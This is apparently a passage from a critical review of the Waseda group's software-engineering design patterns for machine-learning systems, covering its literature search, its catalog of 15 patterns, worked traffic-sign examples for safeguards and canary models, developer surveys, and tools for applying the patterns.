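No replication or larger user trial seems to have appeared since, and the group's later evaluations are case studies. *Evaluation of The Generality of Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems* (Husen, Runpakprakun and colleagues, April 2024), a conference poster, compares the traffic-sign case with a system that helps doctors diagnose from OCT images, a type of scan often used on the retina. It concludes that M3S can handle differences in how teams analyze a system, but that tasks other than classification need further investigation. The automobile case that Okubo and colleagues presented in May 2025 is also an example, not a controlled trial.

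## Literature reviews and surveys: the catalog of design patterns

M3S helps a team work out what a learned component must achieve. It helps less with building the rest of the system, for which Washizaki's group has a catalog of 15 design patterns. The group collected existing patterns from papers, books and web pages, so the evidence for them comes from a literature review and surveys of developers.

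### The 2019 search

For *Studying Software Engineering Patterns for Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Washizaki, Uchida and colleagues searched the Engineering Village database on 14 August 2019 for papers on machine learning that also contained words such as "design pattern", "anti-pattern", "workflow" or "practice". Two days later they ran similar queries on Google to find gray literature, meaning blogs, talks and other documents outside academic publishing. They found 23 papers and 48 gray documents through these searches, and nine more by following up references.

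Two of the researchers checked each document, first by title and abstract and then in full, and kept the 38 that dealt with software-engineering practices for machine-learning systems. They extracted 69 patterns from these documents, 33 of which concerned the architecture and design of such systems. Eight of the 33 were anti-patterns, common designs that cause trouble. One example is the "pipeline jungle", a tangle of code for scraping, joining and sampling data that developers can test only by running all of it.

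This search would be hard to repeat because Google returns far more than 48 results for such common words, and the researchers give no rule for where they stopped. One of the two Google queries, as printed, does not contain the words "machine learning".

It is also unclear how often the solutions recur. The researchers found 30 of the 33 patterns in only one document each, and 12 of them in the same document, a 2015 paper on technical debt by Sculley and other Google engineers. Pattern writers usually look for about three independent uses before they call a solution a pattern. A single document can describe several uses, but the review did not count them.

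The researchers sorted the 33 patterns by stage of the machine-learning pipeline and by phase of software development. Only two concerned requirements analysis. None fell under collecting, cleaning or labeling data, which is odd because one of the 33 is the data lake, a store for raw data. The researchers attributed the imbalance to their focus on architecture and design. For a team using M3S, the catalog is therefore mostly relevant after the requirements have been defined.

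### From 33 patterns to 15

By late 2020 the group had reduced the list to 15 patterns and dropped the anti-patterns. It presented the catalog to a wider audience in *Software Engineering Design Patterns for Machine Learning Applications* (Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues, 2022), an article in the magazine *Computer*.

| Class | Pattern | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Different Workloads in Different Computing Environments | Runs data collection, processing, training and prediction on separate machines |
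| Topology | Distinguish Business Logic from ML Models | Separates ordinary program logic from the model |
| Topology | ML Gateway Routing Architecture | Puts a gateway in front of all services to direct each request |
| Topology | Microservice Architecture for ML | Offers machine-learning functions as services with fixed inputs and outputs |
| Topology | Lambda Architecture for ML | Processes data both in batches and in real time, then merges the results |
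| Topology | Kappa Architecture for ML | Uses one engine for live data and for reprocessing old data |
| Programming | Data Lake for ML | Stores data in as raw a form as possible |
| Programming | Separation of Concerns and Modularization of ML Components | Splits computations by complexity |
| Programming | Encapsulate ML Models within Rule-base Safeguards | Surrounds the model with fixed rules that handle doubtful outputs |
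| Programming | Discard PoC Code | Throws away the code of a trial version and rebuilds it properly |
| Model operation | Parameter–Server Abstraction | Spreads training over many machines that share one set of parameters |
| Model operation | Data Flows Up, Model Flows Down | Trains a shared model while private data stays on users' devices |
| Model operation | Secure Aggregation | Encrypts each device's data and computes only totals and averages |
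| Model operation | Deployable Canary Model | Runs an explainable model beside the main one and monitors the differences |
| Model operation | ML Versioning | Records the model, data, training system and code so that others can reproduce a result |

For ten of the 15 patterns, the group's 2020 list still cites only one source from outside the group. For Separation of Concerns, it cites only a paper that two of the group's members co-wrote. The M3S prototype already uses ML Versioning in effect, through Data Version Control.

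The group also described individual patterns in a series of papers for conferences on pattern writing, *Software Engineering Patterns for Machine Learning Applications (SEP4MLA)*. Washizaki, Khomh and Guéhéneuc (2020) described four patterns in the first part, and Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues (2020) described three more in the second. Further papers followed each year until 2023. Together the five parts cover 11 of the 15 patterns. The four without a full description in the series are Separation of Concerns, Discard PoC Code, Parameter–Server Abstraction and Secure Aggregation.

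At these conferences, an experienced author advises on each draft and other participants discuss it in a workshop. The group went there partly because no independent reader had checked its patterns. The workshop can improve a pattern's description, but participants don't build a system to test whether the pattern works.

eAI paid for only part of this. The literature review dates from 2019 and the main practitioner survey from July 2020, while the project began in January 2021. The project's grant number appears in the acknowledgments of the second part, which the group finished after an October 2020 workshop, and again in the fourth part from 2022. Other Japanese grants supported both papers, and Canadian funders contributed to the earlier one. So eAI helped to pay for writing the patterns up, but not for the original search.

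### Separating business logic from the model

The pattern "Distinguish Business Logic from ML Models" applies to any system whose output depends on machine learning. Developers retrain a model regularly and cannot fully predict its behavior, while business rules change with the needs of the company. If the code mixes the two, developers have trouble finding out which one caused a wrong output.

The solution comes from a 2019 paper by Haruki Yokoyama. Developers sort the components into three layers by responsibility and define interfaces between ordinary and learned components. They separate the data flows for business functions, predictions while the system is running, and model development. In a car, the sign classifier would pass a speed limit through an interface to the controller that sets the car's speed. Engineers can record what crosses the interface, so if the classifier passed on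 30 km/h and the car drove at 80, they would know that the fault was in the controller.

The pattern requires someone to design and maintain an interface, which protects the rest of the system less than it would in ordinary software. A retrained classifier may return results in the same format but make different errors. An unchanged controller tuned to the old errors could then behave badly. The pattern makes clear which part produced a wrong result, but it doesn't help explain why the model made the error.

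The gateway pattern extends the same idea to several services. Washizaki, Khomh and Guéhéneuc (2022), in the fourth part of the series, use the example of a chatbot in the messaging program Slack. Without a gateway, the chat interface has to handle the details of both an ordinary calendar service and a conversation service based on machine learning. With a gateway, it sends every request to the same place. Washizaki and colleagues list two possible drawbacks: each request takes longer, and if the gateway fails, users lose access to every service behind it.

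### Rules around a model

The pattern Encapsulate ML Models within Rule-base Safeguards is for highly autonomous systems whose failure could harm people, businesses or the environment. In the second part of the series, Washizaki and colleagues refer to a ten-level scale of automation in which a computer at level seven or above acts without waiting for human approval. Nobody can guarantee that a model in such a system is correct, and noise, deliberate attacks and gradual changes in the data can worsen its performance.

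The solution, taken from a 2018 paper by Kläs and Vollmer, has three parts:

- The model delivers each output with an estimate of its uncertainty that the system has good reason to trust.
- A safeguard applies fixed, checkable rules to that output. The rules take into account how likely the output is to be wrong and what a mistake would lead to. The safeguard can consult another source of information or make the system more cautious.
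- The rest of the program uses an interface that hides both the model and the safeguard.

One of the group's examples is a health program that adapts to its user. If the user's health declines slowly enough, the model may come to treat a dangerous condition as normal. A rule with fixed limits, based on general medical knowledge, would block the resulting advice.

This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, adds a safeguard to the earlier speed-sign classifier, which reads 8% of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h. The safeguard compares each reading with the speed limit in a digital map. If they agree, the car adopts that limit. Otherwise, it keeps to the lower of the two and reads more images.

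Suppose the map wrongly gives 80 km/h at 5% of 30 km/h signs, for instance because of new roadworks. If map and classifier errors are independent, the car will wrongly adopt 80 km/h at 8% × 5%, or 0.4%, of 30 km/h signs. The system would then meet the 1% limit that the classifier alone fails.

The errors may well be correlated. Signs at roadworks are often temporary, dirty or badly placed. If the classifier misreads 30% of the signs where the map is also wrong, the rate at which both are wrong becomes 30% × 5%, or 1.5%, and the system fails. Engineers who tested the map and the classifier separately would not notice this.

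The safeguard also rejects correct readings. Suppose the map wrongly gives 30 km/h at 5% of 80 km/h signs. The classifier reads 98% of 80 km/h signs correctly, so at about 4.9% of these signs the car would at first keep to 30 km/h despite a correct reading, which could be dangerous on a fast road.

This pattern makes the system's response to uncertainty explicit, so an inspector can read and test the rules without understanding the neural network. It does not explain why the network misreads a sign, and the quality of the network's uncertainty estimate remains unknown unless someone tests it separately. Washizaki and colleagues add that safeguards suit risks that people know about and only partly understand, but do not protect against risks that nobody has thought of.

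### A simpler model as a check

In the fifth part of the series, Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues (2023) describe the Explainable Proxy Model, a pattern for highly accurate models whose results are hard to explain or reproduce. Developers build a second model, called a canary, that approximates the main one, and monitor how much their outputs differ. The pattern looks like a renamed version of the Deployable Canary Model, which the group found in a company's 2018 blog post. However, the 2023 paper classifies it as a topology pattern instead of a model-operation pattern.

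Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small decision tree agrees with the sign classifier on 90% of images. If the car sees 10,000 images a day, the two will disagree about 1,000 times on a normal day, which is too many to inspect. If the images are independent, the daily count would typically vary by only about 30 by chance, so a rise to 1,300 would be a clear sign that the images or one of the models had changed. With these numbers, the canary is more useful for detecting change than for catching individual errors.

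The team has to build, run and update a second model, and replace it whenever retraining changes the main one substantially. The team must also decide how closely the canary should follow the main model. A very simple canary is easy to explain but often disagrees with the main model. A close imitation disagrees less, partly because it copies the main model's mistakes. If the tree learned from the classifier's own outputs, it may misread the same 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h, and no alarm will follow.

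The pattern gives engineers a readable approximation of the main model and a record of when that approximation fails. The path through a decision tree explains how the tree reached its answer, but not how the main model did, because the neural network may have reached the same answer in a different way.

### What developers knew and used

For their 2019 paper, Washizaki and colleagues also asked more than 760 developers at Japanese companies how they designed machine-learning systems, and nine replied. Seven gathered requirements ad hoc, and none used patterns to do so. Six ensured non-functional qualities ad hoc, while one used patterns. The developers who used patterns mentioned ones that were not specific to machine learning.

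The researchers had expected few replies, because most of the people they contacted did not work with machine learning. They concluded that developers need dedicated patterns, but they inferred this from answers about what developers did.

For the next survey, reported in *Practitioners' insights on machine-learning software engineering design patterns* (2020), Washizaki, Takeuchi and colleagues questioned people who had attended an online seminar on such patterns in July 2020. *SQuaRE Matters*, Washizaki's account of a talk on software quality standards, gives some of the results. Of more than 300 participants, 52 answered. Most respondents considered whether the system performs its functions properly, and over 40% considered maintainability, reliability, security and usability. Among qualities of the model and its predictions, robustness was the top concern, followed by explainability and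 accuracy.

With 52 answers, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about 13 points even in a random sample. This sample was not random, and people who attend a seminar on patterns probably know more about them than most developers do.

Washizaki compares these concerns with the qualities that the 15 patterns address. The patterns cover maintainability, reliability and robustness well, and security, usability and explainability less well. The comparison helps decide which patterns to look for next, and the 2023 paper on the proxy model describes a pattern for explainability more fully. However, the group judged coverage by looking for relevant statements or keywords in each pattern's problem and solution, so its analysis shows which qualities a pattern is supposed to improve but not whether it improves them.

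In their 2022 article, Washizaki and colleagues concluded that if more developers knew about the patterns, more might adopt them. That may be true, but wider adoption would be good only if the patterns work.

Surveys like these can show whether developers recognize a pattern and believe they use it. The figures for use are uncertain because a developer may separate business logic from the model without knowing that the design has a name. To find out whether the separation helps, researchers would have to measure, for example, how long teams take to replace a model with and without it. For a safeguard, they would have to count the dangerous readings it lets through and the correct ones it rejects.

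### Google's book and later catalogs

The best-known alternative, *Machine Learning Design Patterns* (Lakshmanan, Robinson and Munn, 2020), arranges its patterns by where they belong in a typical machine-learning workflow, starting with input representation. Its publisher, O'Reilly, counts 30 patterns and describes the three authors as Google engineers. The topics include data representation, reproducibility, explainability and fairness. Washizaki's group treats the book as a collection of patterns for designing models, in contrast to the group's own patterns for the surrounding software. That distinction is slightly oversimplified, because the book also covers putting models into operation, and its material on reproducibility overlaps with ML Versioning.

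The sources of evidence differ more clearly. The Google engineers say in their opening chapter, *The Need for Machine Learning Design Patterns*, that they observed the patterns while working with hundreds of machine-learning teams. Their experience is probably a better guide to what recurs in practice than a single blog post. But readers have to trust the engineers' judgment, whereas anyone can check the Waseda group's patterns against the documents it lists as sources. Neither method includes a comparison with systems built another way.

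More catalogs have appeared since then. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (2023), a literature review by other researchers, identifies 70 patterns, some new and others adapted from conventional software. *Extracting Design Patterns from Mined Component Models of ML-Enabled Systems* (2026) derives 14 patterns from 49 system diagrams found in academic and practitioner literature, instead of from written advice. Using diagrams addresses the main weakness of the 2019 review because researchers can count how often a design recurs in them. According to the 2026 paper, a coherent set of patterns for these systems is still missing, seven years after Washizaki's group began looking for one.

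None of the 15 patterns in the Waseda catalog deals with prompts or with agents built on language models, which is unsurprising for a list that grew out of a 2019 search. In 2025, members of the group published a taxonomy of prompt patterns, which are reusable ways of instructing a language model. Of the older patterns, the safeguard seems the easiest to apply to agents. For example, a fixed rule can stop an agent from making a payment above a certain amount, but it is much harder to write one that recognizes bad advice in free text.

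### Finding and applying the patterns

To make the catalog easier to use, the group has also expressed patterns in enterprise architecture notation, so that a company can place them in the same diagrams as its business processes. In 2023 its members worked on detecting patterns in code automatically. A reliable detector could measure pattern use without relying on what developers remember or which names they know. Researchers could also use it to compare systems with and without a pattern, although teams that use patterns may differ in other ways too.

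In *機械学習信頼性ソリューションパターンにおけるパターン適用支援の枠組みの提案*, Ayukawa, Gutsche and colleagues (2024) address mistakes in applying patterns. They work with a related set of patterns for arguing that a machine-learning system is reliable, including the rule-based safeguard, DNN repair and defenses against adversarial attacks. They had themselves made an error when adding a complicated pattern to a safety argument, and took a long time to find it because they had unconsciously assumed that anything from a pattern must be right.

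Their solution is a plugin for Astah System Safety, the modeling program that M3S uses. Experts first enter the definition of each pattern. An engineer then chooses a pattern and indicates which of its elements already exist in the argument, and the plugin creates and connects the rest. The researchers place this work in the safety and safety-case parts of the M3S process.

They demonstrated the plugin on a safety argument for a traffic-sign classifier whose team cannot use a large training set. The argument already contained the goal of ensuring good training and a strategy of manipulating the data. The plugin added the missing steps of a pattern called Training Data Sampling, including a goal that the team has sampled the data properly and, to support that goal, a parameter value that the project must meet.

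The plugin prevents some structural errors, such as linking to the wrong element. An engineer can still type the wrong identifier, and has to know which pattern to choose. The plugin also cannot check whether the sampling was proper, so a team could produce an argument that looks complete but has weak evidence. Ayukawa and colleagues conclude that engineers without expertise in machine learning can apply patterns correctly with the plugin, but the engineer in their case study is hypothetical. They plan an experiment to compare how quickly and accurately people apply patterns with and without it.
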